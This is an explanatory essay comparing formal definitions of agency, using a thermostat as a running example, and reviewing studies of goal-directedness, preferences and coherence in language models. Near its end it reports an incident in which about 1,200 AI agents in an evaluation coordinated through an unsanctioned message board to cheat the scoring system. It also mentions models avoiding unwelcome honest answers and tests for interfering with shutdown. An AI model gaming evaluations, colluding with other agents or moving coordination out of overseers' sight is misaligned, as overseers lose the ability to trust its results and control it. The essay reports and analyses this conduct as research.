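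| Correct responses | Target temperatures considered | Probability that the thermostat is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 59% |
| 20 | 10 | 37% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 98% |

The jump in the last row comes from a minor feature of the formulas. The device has two unknown probabilities and the agent has only one, which handicaps the device more as the record gets longer. A device with a single error rate wouldn't have this problem.

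An observer could try to avoid such choices by including every possible program in the list of devices, but the list would then include agents too, since some programs pursue goals. Describing an agent as a device would take at most a fixed number of extra bits, enough to specify a general planning program. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising programs for their running time. They also suggest an extra penalty on goals, because the formula doesn't penalise agents for planning time and could otherwise favour them too much. This may work well, but the observer would also have to choose the size of the goal penalty.

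Kenton and colleagues make two objections to this approach. When a system has very few possible behaviours, a goal can't compress them much. Our thermostat has only four possible rules, so two bits are enough to pick one out. The method may also classify the rock in the pipe as an agent, because it considers only what the rock does and not what it would do if the pipe changed.

The two definitions also disagree about more impressive systems. Part of AlphaGo is a neural network that plays Go well without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues think there is a strong case for describing it as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its connection strengths. But the network's policy is fixed, so if the rules changed to make the player with less territory win, it would presumably keep trying to surround more. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, it would therefore be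 an agent only in combination with its training. I don't think any observation could settle this, because both sides can agree on everything the network does and would do.

### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the verdict with a number. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, compares a system's behaviour with that of an imagined agent that prefers better actions to a degree set by β. Given a reading, the imagined agent takes each action with probability

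p_β(action | reading) = e^(β × EU(action)) / sum over all actions of e^(β × EU).

If β is zero, it chooses at random. As β grows, it chooses the best action more and more reliably. This formula assumes as little as possible about an agent beyond how well it does. The score for a single decision is

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln p_β(action | reading) − ln(1/number of actions)],

where the average is over what the system actually does. A system that makes several decisions gets the sum of these terms. The score measures how much better the goal predicts the system's behaviour than random guessing does.

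MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. With the best β, its moves have an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 under random guessing, so the score is 0.19. The same calculation applies to a thermostat with two actions and the goal of bringing the room closer to 20 degrees.

| How often the thermostat takes the better action | Score |
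|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The last row describes our thermostat after somebody has turned the heater into a cooler. It now makes the room worse every time, but its goal-directedness score is just as large as before, because always doing the wrong thing is as unlikely to be an accident as always doing the right thing. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such cases could be given a negative sign, which would still leave the size of the score unchanged. Kenton and colleagues concluded from the same alteration that the thermostat wasn't an agent.

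The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. In one experiment, a simulated walker had to reach a goal on a windy grid without falling off a cliff. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal from one square to three, the best policy's score dropped from 37.8 to 16.8. Nearly any behaviour achieves an easy goal, so achieving it is weak evidence that a system is pursuing it. For the same reason, a thermostat would score near zero for the goal of keeping a living room between 5 and 35 degrees.

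If we don't know the goal, we can choose some target variables and search for the goal over them that gives the highest score. The thermostat scores very high if the variable is room temperature and zero if it is the weather, which it can't influence. If the variable is the position of its own switch, every thermostat with a fixed rule gets the maximum, even one that never turns the heating on, since we can always say that its goal is to have the switch where its rule puts it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend reading the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that the chosen variables provide, and a low score may only mean that we chose the wrong variables.

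MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result that limits what their score can show about a system's final goal. Suppose a heater affects the residents' comfort only by changing the room's temperature. The thermostat must then be at least as goal-directed towards temperature as towards comfort, so we can't use the score to determine which of the two is its final goal. We also can't use it to distinguish a goal about the room's temperature from a goal about the sensor's reading if the two always agree in the situations we observe. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments of the kind Kenton and colleagues propose might help, but they leave this for future work.

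### Finding an entity in the physics

All of these methods begin with a system that somebody has already picked out, or at least with a short list of variables. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, begins with a whole universe. If the laws of physics determine everything that happens, agents seem never to make anything happen. Yet regions of space that contain people clearly differ from regions that don't. Biehl looks for this kind of difference in simple mathematical universes called Markov chains, in which the present state determines the probability of each possible next state. The Game of Life is a special case where these probabilities are always 0 or 1.

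Biehl's first task is to find entities, the things that might turn out to be agents. An entity is a pattern across space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. To test a pattern, we divide it into parts and calculate

integration = log₂ [P(whole pattern) / (P(part 1) × P(part 2) × …)].

We repeat this for every possible division and keep the lowest result. The pattern is an entity if that result is above zero.

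For example, the two halves of the pattern "the reading is cold, and a minute later the heater is on" might each occur 50% of the time. If a working thermostat makes them always occur together, the integration is log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. Adding a coin that lands heads in another house lowers the pattern's probability to 0.25. Separating the coin from the rest gives log₂[0.25/(0.5 × 0.5)] = 0, so the larger pattern isn't an entity.

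The idea suits living things, because half an organism is much rarer than a whole one, but Biehl notes that soap bubbles also qualify. The thermostat example also shows that an entity can extend beyond the device's casing, since the heater is part of the pattern. Biehl uses patterns that extend through time because separate snapshots can leave it unclear whether an entity has persisted. For example, when two gliders collide in the Game of Life and one emerges, snapshots don't show which glider, if either, has survived.

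Roughly speaking, an entity perceives a difference in its surroundings if that difference affects how the entity continues. It acts if its surroundings alone don't determine how it continues, so that a different entity in the same surroundings could do something else. Our simplified thermostat perceives the difference between cold and warm but doesn't act, because the reading determines its next state. McCarthy's original does act, because one bit of memory, whether its switch is on or off, is enough under this definition. At 20 degrees it leaves the heating as it is, so two such thermostats in identical rooms can behave differently if one is on and the other is off.

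Biehl's thesis doesn't define goals, so it doesn't settle whether a thermostat is an agent. The calculations are also infeasible for large systems without major approximations, and the worked examples have only two interacting variables. The method requires the universe's basic variables, its laws and the probabilities of its starting states, but nobody has to identify the thermostat in advance.

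### Four conditions and four choices

Abel and colleagues argue that no definition can avoid such prior choices. They take four conditions for agency from earlier philosophical work and try to show that each depends on part of a reference frame.

An agent must be an individual with a boundary. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick that a person is holding can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.

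An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not. Abel and colleagues think that distinguishing these cases requires a choice of causal variables, and they rely here on the frame dependence that Kenton and colleagues had already acknowledged.

An agent must have a goal, but even a rock's behavior, like the broken thermostat's, fits some goal, such as rolling downhill. The frame must therefore include a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.

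Finally, an agent must adapt its behaviour in pursuit of its goal. Our thermostat adapts if any response to a new reading counts as adaptation, but not if its rule has to change, because it always responds to the same reading in the same way. It is therefore an agent in one frame and not in another, even if the two frames are otherwise the same.

The argument is plausible but incomplete. Abel and colleagues say that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof. Also, even if each condition depends on the frame, the verdict on every system need not vary. An agent has to meet all four conditions, so an object that failed one of them in every reasonable frame would never be an agent, however much the other three varied. We can make almost anything an agent if we allow frames with absurdly low standards, so the interesting question is how much verdicts vary among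 reasonable frames. The answer depends on which frames are reasonable.

### Whether frame dependence makes agency arbitrary

Velocity also depends on a reference frame, but people don't regard it as made up. A passenger walking forward on a train that moves at 30 metres per second might have a speed of 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and adding or subtracting the train's speed converts one into the other.

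Agency, like velocity, is relative to a frame, which here means a choice of variables and a range of situations. Once we have chosen the frame, anyone who calculates the thermostat's score will get the same result. But nobody has found a general rule for converting results between frames, as we can with velocity. If we redraw the boundary around the switch alone, we generally have to recalculate the score.

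The frames that Abel and colleagues describe also involve two kinds of choice. Measuring a train's speed requires a reference point, such as the track. Deciding whether the train is fast also requires a standard, and people may reasonably set different standards for a steam train and an express. Choosing a boundary or a set of variables is like choosing a reference point, while deciding what counts as a meaningful goal or enough adaptation is more like deciding what counts as fast. So agency seems to be relational in some respects and conventional in others. A score like MacDermott and colleagues' reduces the need for convention, because we can use it without deciding how much goal-directedness is enough.

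Agency looks less arbitrary than the comparison suggests, because some frames for agency lead to much better predictions than others, whereas in Newtonian mechanics the train's frame is as good as the track's. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might provide a principle for choosing between frames for agency, though they haven't developed one.

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, point out that a system can simplify itself, as an observer does, by compressing its microscopic details into a few variables that then constrain what it does. For example, the bacterium *E. coli* switches off genes for respiration when its surroundings get warmer, in anticipation of running out of oxygen. Its chemistry makes temperature a useful signal, whatever variables biologists choose. Horibe and Suzuki connect agency with the gap between what a system anticipates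 and what happens, and between the system's own dynamics and an observer's model of them.

Even a thermostat supports part of this argument. Many contain a metal strip that bends as it warms, which reduces an enormous number of molecular collisions to a single curve. An observer who describes the thermostat in terms of temperature uses a variable the device already uses. But the thermostat doesn't anticipate anything, and its goal came from its designers. Horibe and Suzuki separate artificial systems with assigned objectives from organisms that generate their own. Their argument helps us choose variables, but we would still have to decide whether a goal must be self-generated to count.

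### Descriptions without a describer

If agency is a matter of description, it may seem that there must already be an agent to do the describing. People say that an agent is just an abstraction, and *What is an agent in reductionist materialism?*, a question on LessWrong, asks whom it is an abstraction for. If the answer is "an agent", the explanation is circular.

One reply in the discussion was that the *Odyssey* has the same problem, since a poem is also an abstraction from ink or sound. The questioner agreed but found the problem less pressing for the *Odyssey*, because it is easy to imagine putting the poem on a computer and much harder to say what putting an agent on one would involve. Another commenter tried to build up a definition of an agent without mentioning observers, as a persistent thing that uses free energy to maintain itself and contains a miniature model of its surroundings.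 The commenter admitted that this outline had plenty of holes but didn't think circularity was one of them.

I think the circle is easier to break than it looks, because "description" can mean either an act, which needs somebody to perform it, or a mathematical relation between a short string of symbols and a long one. The definitions above use only the relation. MacDermott and colleagues' formula contains a system, some variables and a set of imagined policies, but no observer. A thermostat that kept working after everyone had left the planet would still score 0.69 for goal-directedness towards room temperature. Somebody has to choose the variables to calculate that score, just as somebody has to choose a reference frame to measure a train's speed, but the train moves relative to the track whether or not anybody measures it.

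### Programs that the universe runs

Vanessa Kosoy replied differently in the same discussion. In her view, agency is fundamental in one sense, because we can't ask which theory of physics is true without an agent that has hypotheses. She bases this on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory she developed with Alexander Appel that also offers a way to find agents in a universe without being told where they are.

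*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) begins with a problem for AIXI-like agents. The laws of physics don't single out any observer, so such an agent needs extra rules to translate the state of the universe into what its camera records, and its decisions into the movements of its motors. These rules can make its hypotheses much longer. Kosoy and Appel define an agent that doesn't need them. Each of its hypotheses jointly describes the physical state of the universe and the outputs of computer programs. The agent has to be uncertain about programs as well as physics because it can't work out what every program would output.

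The agent then uses a calculation called the bridge transform to determine which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the universe's physical state depends on what the program outputs. Suppose a program takes the reading "cold" and outputs either "on" or "off", and we don't know which. Our hypothesis says that the heater is on a minute after a cold reading if and only if the program outputs "on". We can therefore infer the output by checking the heater at that time. We can't infer it from the position of the Moon, which is compatible with either output. On this hypothesis, the universe runs the program in the thermostat but not in the Moon.

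An agent that knows its own source code can use the same method to find itself, by working out which inputs the universe is running that code on. It can also look for other agents, which Kosoy defines as programs that the universe runs and that score highly on a measure of intelligence. A program scores higher when fewer alternative programs would do as well at some goal. A working thermostat, for example, follows the best of four possible rules. If we treat the four as equally likely, only one in four does as well, so the thermostat scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits and is barely an agent.

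The method works only if there is something the agent doesn't know. If we ask whether the universe is running the program that adds 2 and 2, the answer is always yes, because we can't consider any output but 4 and so can't check whether the universe would be different if the output were. Kosoy says that with ordinary probabilities, the transform similarly implies that more or less every program is always running. The method needs the looser kind of uncertainty that infra-Bayesianism provides, in which an agent can decline to assign a single probability.

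Kosoy's claim about the viewpoint agent is stronger than the usual remark that every description needs someone to make it, because which programs the universe runs depends on a set of beliefs, and those beliefs must leave some outputs open. Other agents are then no more mysterious than rocks, but an agent can identify them only relative to its own beliefs.

The claim still seems too strong to me. The theory needs a set of beliefs, but a set of beliefs is a mathematical object, and its consequences are the same whether or not anybody holds it. We could write down the beliefs of a being that never existed and calculate which programs the universe runs according to them. So we can't eliminate the beliefs from the formula, but the formula doesn't need an agent who holds them. Only an agent can investigate physics, but that doesn't make physics depend on agents, just as distant galaxies don't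 depend on the telescopes astronomers need to study them.

Kosoy could fairly reply that without a viewpoint agent, nothing would make one set of beliefs more relevant than another. She thinks different agents in the same universe can probably agree about which programs are running, which would make the result objective. But such agreement would also weaken her claim, because the choice of viewpoint would then make little difference to which other agents exist.

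In its original form, the theory also required that an agent never prefer the universe to run fewer programs. An agent therefore had to rank the destruction of the universe as the worst possible outcome, and a selfish agent could consider nothing worse than its own death. Many people can imagine worse outcomes, and Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the requirement with new definitions. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative".

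The table gives each definition's verdict on the simplified thermostat and what somebody has to fix before reaching it.

| Definition | Verdict on the thermostat | What must be fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent alone, but an agent together with its design process | The variables, which of them are mechanisms, and whether the design process counts |
| Orseau and colleagues | Borderline | The inputs and outputs, and the lists of possible goals and devices with their weights |
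| MacDermott and colleagues | 0.69 out of 0.69 towards room temperature | The decision and target variables, and the range of situations |
| Biehl | Perceives but doesn't act; no verdict on goals | The basic variables, the laws and the probabilities of starting states |
| Abel and colleagues | An agent in some frames and not in others | The boundary, the causal variables, and what counts as a goal and as adapting |
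| Kosoy and Appel | A running program with a very low score | A set of beliefs about physics and programs, the goal, and the alternative programs |

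## Whether AI systems fit the agent description better as they improve

AI developers replace their systems every few months with more capable ones. Whether the agent description fits the newer systems better is a question about its regime of validity, meaning the tasks, lengths of time and levels of capability for which "it pursues goal G" correctly predicts what an AI system will do.

The agent description is more likely to fail on longer tasks because lapses accumulate. Suppose a system has a 1% chance at each step of abandoning its goal, and never returns to it. After 69 steps, there is about a 50% chance that it has abandoned the goal. A better system, with a 0.1% chance per step, reaches the same odds after 693 steps. The description now works for ten times as long, but if people respond by assigning tasks that are ten times as long, the description will fail just as often by the end.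 A system that notices and corrects its lapses could do better than either.

### What success at long tasks implies

A theorem gives some support to the idea that more capable systems fit the description better. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any system that reliably achieves a wide enough range of long-horizon goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, however its developers built or trained it. They make three main assumptions:

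- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change.
- The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions, and always responds in the same way to the same history and goal.
- For every goal made up of at most n subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

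Let P be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. Someone who knows only the agent's policy can then estimate P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition that happens half the time, the error is at most about 0.075 if the agent can handle goals with 101 subgoals and δ is 0.1. If δ is 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but the error is still at most about 0.02 if it can handle goals with 10,001 subgoals.

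The proof extracts this information by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot has a button that sometimes opens a door. We tell it to press the button 100 times and make it commit in advance to one of two results, either that the door opens at most 30 times or that it opens more often. A competent robot commits to the more likely result. We repeat the test with other thresholds, and if the robot's choice switches at around 62, the door must open roughly 62% of the time.

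The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 1%, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the possible error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. There is no guarantee for goals that the agent must reach in a single step, because Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at such goals while its policy reveals nothing about the probabilities. A thermostat that reacts to one reading at a time is much closer to this case than to the robot.

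Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the third assumption. The world models they recovered from these agents were still fairly accurate on average, and accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, act partly at random or have a narrower range of goals. The model one can recover from an agent that acts partly at random is less accurate.

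Adlam and colleagues set three conditions for agency, the first of which was building a world-model. The theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan, so it doesn't quite establish this condition. The theorem also takes goals as inputs, so it applies to a system that pursues whatever goal somebody gives it and doesn't establish whether the system has goals of its own. Finally, it assumes that the agent succeeds reliably, which is what we wanted to know, and only tests can show whether a particular AI system does.

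### Whether language models have consistent preferences

Most of these tests are on language models, the systems behind chatbots, which are trained first to predict text and then to be helpful. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 of them to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and repeated the questions to estimate how often a model would choose each outcome. They then looked for a set of utilities that would reproduce the choices.

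Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models made more consistent choices. The largest models' preferences formed cycles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) in less than 1% of triples, compared with 25% for random choices. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some models had utilities that no developer would have intended. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

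In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, because answering hypothetical questions has no consequences for a model. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. Many of the preferences had little to do with being helpful, so we could not have predicted them by assuming that a model wants to help the user. Models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

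The trend towards consistency is less certain than it looks, because it depends partly on some weaker models that tend to pick whichever option is in a certain position. Without the models that had the strongest position bias, the trend was moderately weaker for questions from Quora and not statistically significant for tasks from various occupations. The most capable models in the study were GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

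Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit utilities to a fixed list of choices. They tested whether the preferences carry over to new cases. For example, a model that prefers a treatment that eases a disease to a new museum should also prefer a cure to the museum. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model should never become less likely to choose a statement as the statement improves. On average, this held in only 59.5% of cases, and the best result, from Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, was 80.1%. The models could usually tell which version was better, answering correctly about 97% of the time when they compared two versions directly.

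This test is very strict because Ajayi and colleagues ran each comparison 20 times, and one changed answer could be enough to fail a model on all seven versions. The choices still generally followed the right trend, which suggests that models have roughly ordered preferences but not a precise utility function. The results also cast doubt on the idea that consistency comes from size. Without reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25%, 54% and 41%. With reasoning, they scored 58%, 74% and 59%, so the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it.

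Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found a more serious limit. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of further choices of the same kind. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. A panel of other language models, which weren't told about the outcomes, judged which entries were better.

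| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first prompt produced the better entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model prefers, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to perform well, or not | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class", or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could produce better work, but the prospect of an outcome they preferred didn't make them do so. This may not count against the agent description, because a conscientious translator doesn't work harder when the prize goes to a favourite charity either, or because the models may not have believed in the sponsor. However, they did worse work when the outcome was harmful, so they weren't ignoring the consequences altogether. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gives the agent description more support, concluding that models have stable, measurable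 preferences in economic choices. Both findings can be right if the fitted utilities predict which option a model will choose but not how hard it will work.

### Whether models use the abilities they have

When a system fails to achieve a goal, it may be unable to do better or may not be making full use of its abilities. The maximum-entropy score for goal-directedness doesn't separate these. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to do so with the formula

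goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

They estimated what a model could achieve if it fully used its abilities by testing it separately on each part of a task. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A random tower averages 15 centimetres. If a model's measuring skills should let it average 17 centimetres and it actually averages 16.5, its goal-directedness is 0.75.

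A single measurement of an 8-centimetre block was typically off by 0.8 centimetres, but averaging 16 measurements would typically reduce the error to 0.2 centimetres. Models could take as many measurements as they liked. Every model took fewer per block when measuring was the first part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure each several times, but built the towers without doing so, and they were poorly matched.

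Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness score reflects a general property of each model. In a test on Gemini 2.0 Flash, telling the model to "really go for it" made it more goal-directed, but still not fully so.

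These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores don't show how current models would do. But the 2026 models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment also did better work when urged to, so they weren't making full use of their abilities by default. A low score is also ambiguous, because developers may train models to give short answers, and a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing brevity effectively. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that changing a task without making it harder had little effect on the agent it tested, but irrelevant features that looked like goals could distract it.

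### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

If a system that fails at one goal is pursuing another, its mistakes should have a pattern. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) had argued that fears about a superintelligent AI with the wrong goal assume that it would be extremely coherent, whereas humans, the most intelligent animals, are often a "hot mess" of conflicting aims. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this into a measurement by having models attempt the same task many times and splitting the error into two parts:

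error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average attempt is from the right answer, and variance is how much the attempts differ. They call the share of the error due to variance "error-incoherence". Three faulty heating controllers, all meant to set the temperature to 20 degrees, illustrate these terms.

| Temperature set | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 22 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
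| 21 or 23, equally often | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 18 or 22, equally often | 0 | 4 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent mistakes on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error from variance stayed level or rose with model size, although this trend was noisy.

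Larger models still made fewer errors overall. For example, a small model might have a bias² of 20 and a variance of 20, and a large one a bias² of 2 and a variance of 8. Error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, but total error falls from 40 to 10. "It is trying to give the right answer" fits the large model better, but its remaining mistakes are harder to explain by some other goal. The agent description can therefore fit better for one goal and worse for another as a system improves.

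The LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* criticises the measure for this reason. A model with almost no error could have very high error-incoherence, and a rock is perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. Someone who appears to be another co-author agreed in the post's comments that some of the writing overstates what the results imply for superintelligence.

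According to *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, the reasoning-length experiment doesn't settle the hot mess paper's conclusion. Hard questions could make models both reason for longer and guess more. Hägele and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing attempts at the same question, and the longer attempts were still less consistent. But when they gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a model is struggling, not the cause of its inconsistency.

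Averaging can also reduce some of the inconsistency. Averaging nine independent attempts divides the variance by nine and leaves the bias unchanged. This works for exam questions, but an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average over nine attempts. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still treats goal drift in long tasks as an unsolved problem. Drift is hard to catch because it builds up from steps that each look reasonable, and a check at the end may find it only after much work has been wasted.

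### Which part of an AI system is the agent

The heating controller that sets either 18 or 22 degrees might change its setting every minute, or it might pick one when it's switched on and keep it. Across many separate runs, both versions have an error-incoherence of 100%, although each run of the second version has a steady target. Hägele and colleagues compared separate runs of each model, so their results don't show that any single run lacked a goal. Mazeika and colleagues likewise combined answers from independent samples, so the utilities they found describe a model as a whole and may not describe what it pursues in a particular conversation.

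A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and every copy of the model shares them. They do nothing until someone runs them, but they determine how the model responds to any history, so they amount to a policy. If we assign a goal to the weights, it should show up in nearly every conversation, as the aversion to tedious tasks seems to. A goal from a user's instructions belongs to the running instance that received them. For example, two instances of the same model can argue opposite sides of a lawsuit, and no single goal about who should win would predict what both of them write.

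Even one instance may be too large a unit. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses a conversation in which a model's internal activity drifted from a region associated with its usual assistant persona to one associated with a character called Aura. The paper is about minds, but its options also apply to agents. One is to count each persona within a conversation separately. Another is to count a persona as the same mind across all of a model's conversations. The paper leaves the choice open. If the assistant and Aura have different goals, a prediction based on the instance will fail when the persona changes, but one based on the current persona may still hold.

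A unit can also be larger than a single instance. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents running in separate environments during a cybersecurity evaluation communicated through an unsanctioned message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they developed a general way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours, then spent days working together to get the scoring system to accept it. Describing the group as one agent that wanted a high score would predict this persistence and cooperation better than studying any one member.

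But the group didn't behave entirely like one agent. A passage of the investigators' report quoted in a LessWrong discussion describes an agent that judged another's activity to be malicious and declined to take part. The case for treating identical programs as a single agent depended on their making the same choice, but instances with the same weights may choose differently if their histories differ. The group is therefore the right thing to study when predicting whether the cheating would continue after one agent was shut down, but predicting whether an agent would report the others requires looking at that instance and what it has seen.

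## Whether agent foundations needs an exact definition

An AI system can fit the agent description for one question and not for another. Agency could still have an exact definition, which would give agent foundations, the field that looks for a mathematical theory of agents, a definite subject. Physicists exactly define several properties that real objects have only approximately, and they know how large the error is.

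### How physicists define temperature and freezing

The temperature T of a body satisfies

1/T = dS/dE,

where dS/dE is the rate at which the body's entropy S rises as it gains energy E, with its volume and number of particles fixed. Strictly, this needs an infinitely large body, because a finite one has separate energy levels and its entropy rises in steps. For real bodies the error is usually tiny. If we work out the temperature of N atoms of a simple gas from their energy at one moment, the typical fractional error is √(2/(3N)).

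An exact definition of freezing needs the same limit. Physicists define freezing as a sudden jump in properties such as the energy per molecule, but the equations for any finite number of molecules give only smooth curves. Strictly speaking, then, a glass of water freezes over a very narrow range of temperatures, not at a single point. In a simple model that ignores surfaces, a cluster of N water molecules goes from frozen 90% of the time to liquid 90% of the time over about 450/N degrees.

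| Number of particles | Typical error in a gas's temperature | Melting range of ice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 4.5 degrees |
| 1 million | 0.08% | 0.00045 degrees |
| 10²² | 8 parts in a trillion | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ degrees |

This works for a finite glass of water as long as its properties converge as N grows and we can work out from N how far they are from their limits.

### What the limit would be for an agent

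MacDermott and colleagues' proposed score comes close to this pattern. It uses a hypothetical agent with reliability β. If the better of two actions is worth ΔU more, this agent chooses the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e^(β × ΔU)), which is 0.7% when β × ΔU is 5 and 0.005% when it is 10. So we already have an exact definition with a limit, in which the agent always takes the best action as β becomes large, and an error, which is the probability that it chooses the worse one.

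However, we can count the particles in a gas before we measure its temperature, and the count stays the same if we move the gas elsewhere. Researchers fit β to behaviour they have already seen, and they have no law that predicts its value in a new situation.

The theorem about world-models by Richens and colleagues does better in this respect. The error in our estimate of the agent's world-model shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of subgoals the agent can handle, much as the error for a gas shrinks as 1/√N. But the theorem gives no such bound for what the agent is trying to achieve. One could also let the agent's computing power go to infinity, but the limit would be something like AIXI, and an embedded agent differs from AIXI in some respects however capable it becomes.

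An exact definition of agency can allow for degrees, as MacDermott and colleagues' score does. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use a looser graded notion when they write that AI developers increasingly draw on systems that can exercise "some degree of agency".

### Showing that a system lacks a goal

Much of this matters to AI safety because developers want to be able to say "this system does not pursue goal G". If G is avoiding shutdown, testers can check that claim without a theory of agency. Suppose they put the system in 3,000 independent situations where it could interfere with a shutdown, and it never does. They can then be 95% confident that it would interfere in fewer than about 0.1% of such situations, though that could still mean a thousand times in a million.

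The bigger problem is that the figure covers only situations like those tested. A definition of agency would be most useful if testers could learn something from it about other kinds of situations. Researchers disagree about whether any definition can do this, and about what to use instead if none can.

### Concepts before systems

In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) wants researchers to find the right concepts before anybody builds very powerful systems, and takes the theory of computation as the model. Alan Turing worked out what computation is in 1936 by reasoning rather than experiment, and theorists worked out much of quantum computing before anybody had built a quantum computer. Altair hopes for equally precise concepts of a corrigible agent, meaning one that accepts correction, and of a powerful optimiser that doesn't rapidly improve itself.

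Turing's definition is also a good example of an exact definition that real computers fit only approximately. His imaginary machine has unlimited memory, but a laptop computes the same results until its own memory runs out.

On this view, developers should support the claim about G by defining what pursuing G means, proving that systems with a certain structure can't do it, and then building a system with that structure. The order matters because no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do, but programmers can write particular programs together with proofs about them. A proof would cover situations nobody had tested, although developers would still have to show that the machine they built meets the proof's assumptions.

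A commenter on the post objects that people remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, and that computation may have been unusually easy to formalise. Even a correct theorem can be useless in practice, as when an algorithm is fast in theory but would take far too long on any real problem. The commenter also thinks researchers need data to find out which aspects of people and AI systems the agent model fits.

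Another commenter replies that Einstein's thought experiments and Turing's machines came from this kind of thinking, and that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic answers that scientists came to trust such ideas only after checking them against the world.

Turing's definition of computation gained further support when very different definitions from other mathematicians turned out to pick out the same functions. Existing definitions of an agent differ even on whether a thermostat is one. If later definitions keep diverging, the comparison with Turing will look like wishful thinking, but agreement among them would make it much stronger.

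One of Altair's arguments is also weaker now than when the post was written. Altair sets aside experiments on existing models on the grounds that these models don't display the phenomenon that agent foundations studies. The OpenAI agents that cheated together in July 2026 may not be the powerful agents Altair has in mind, but studying them would very likely teach us something about goals.

### Whether agency is like life or like space and time

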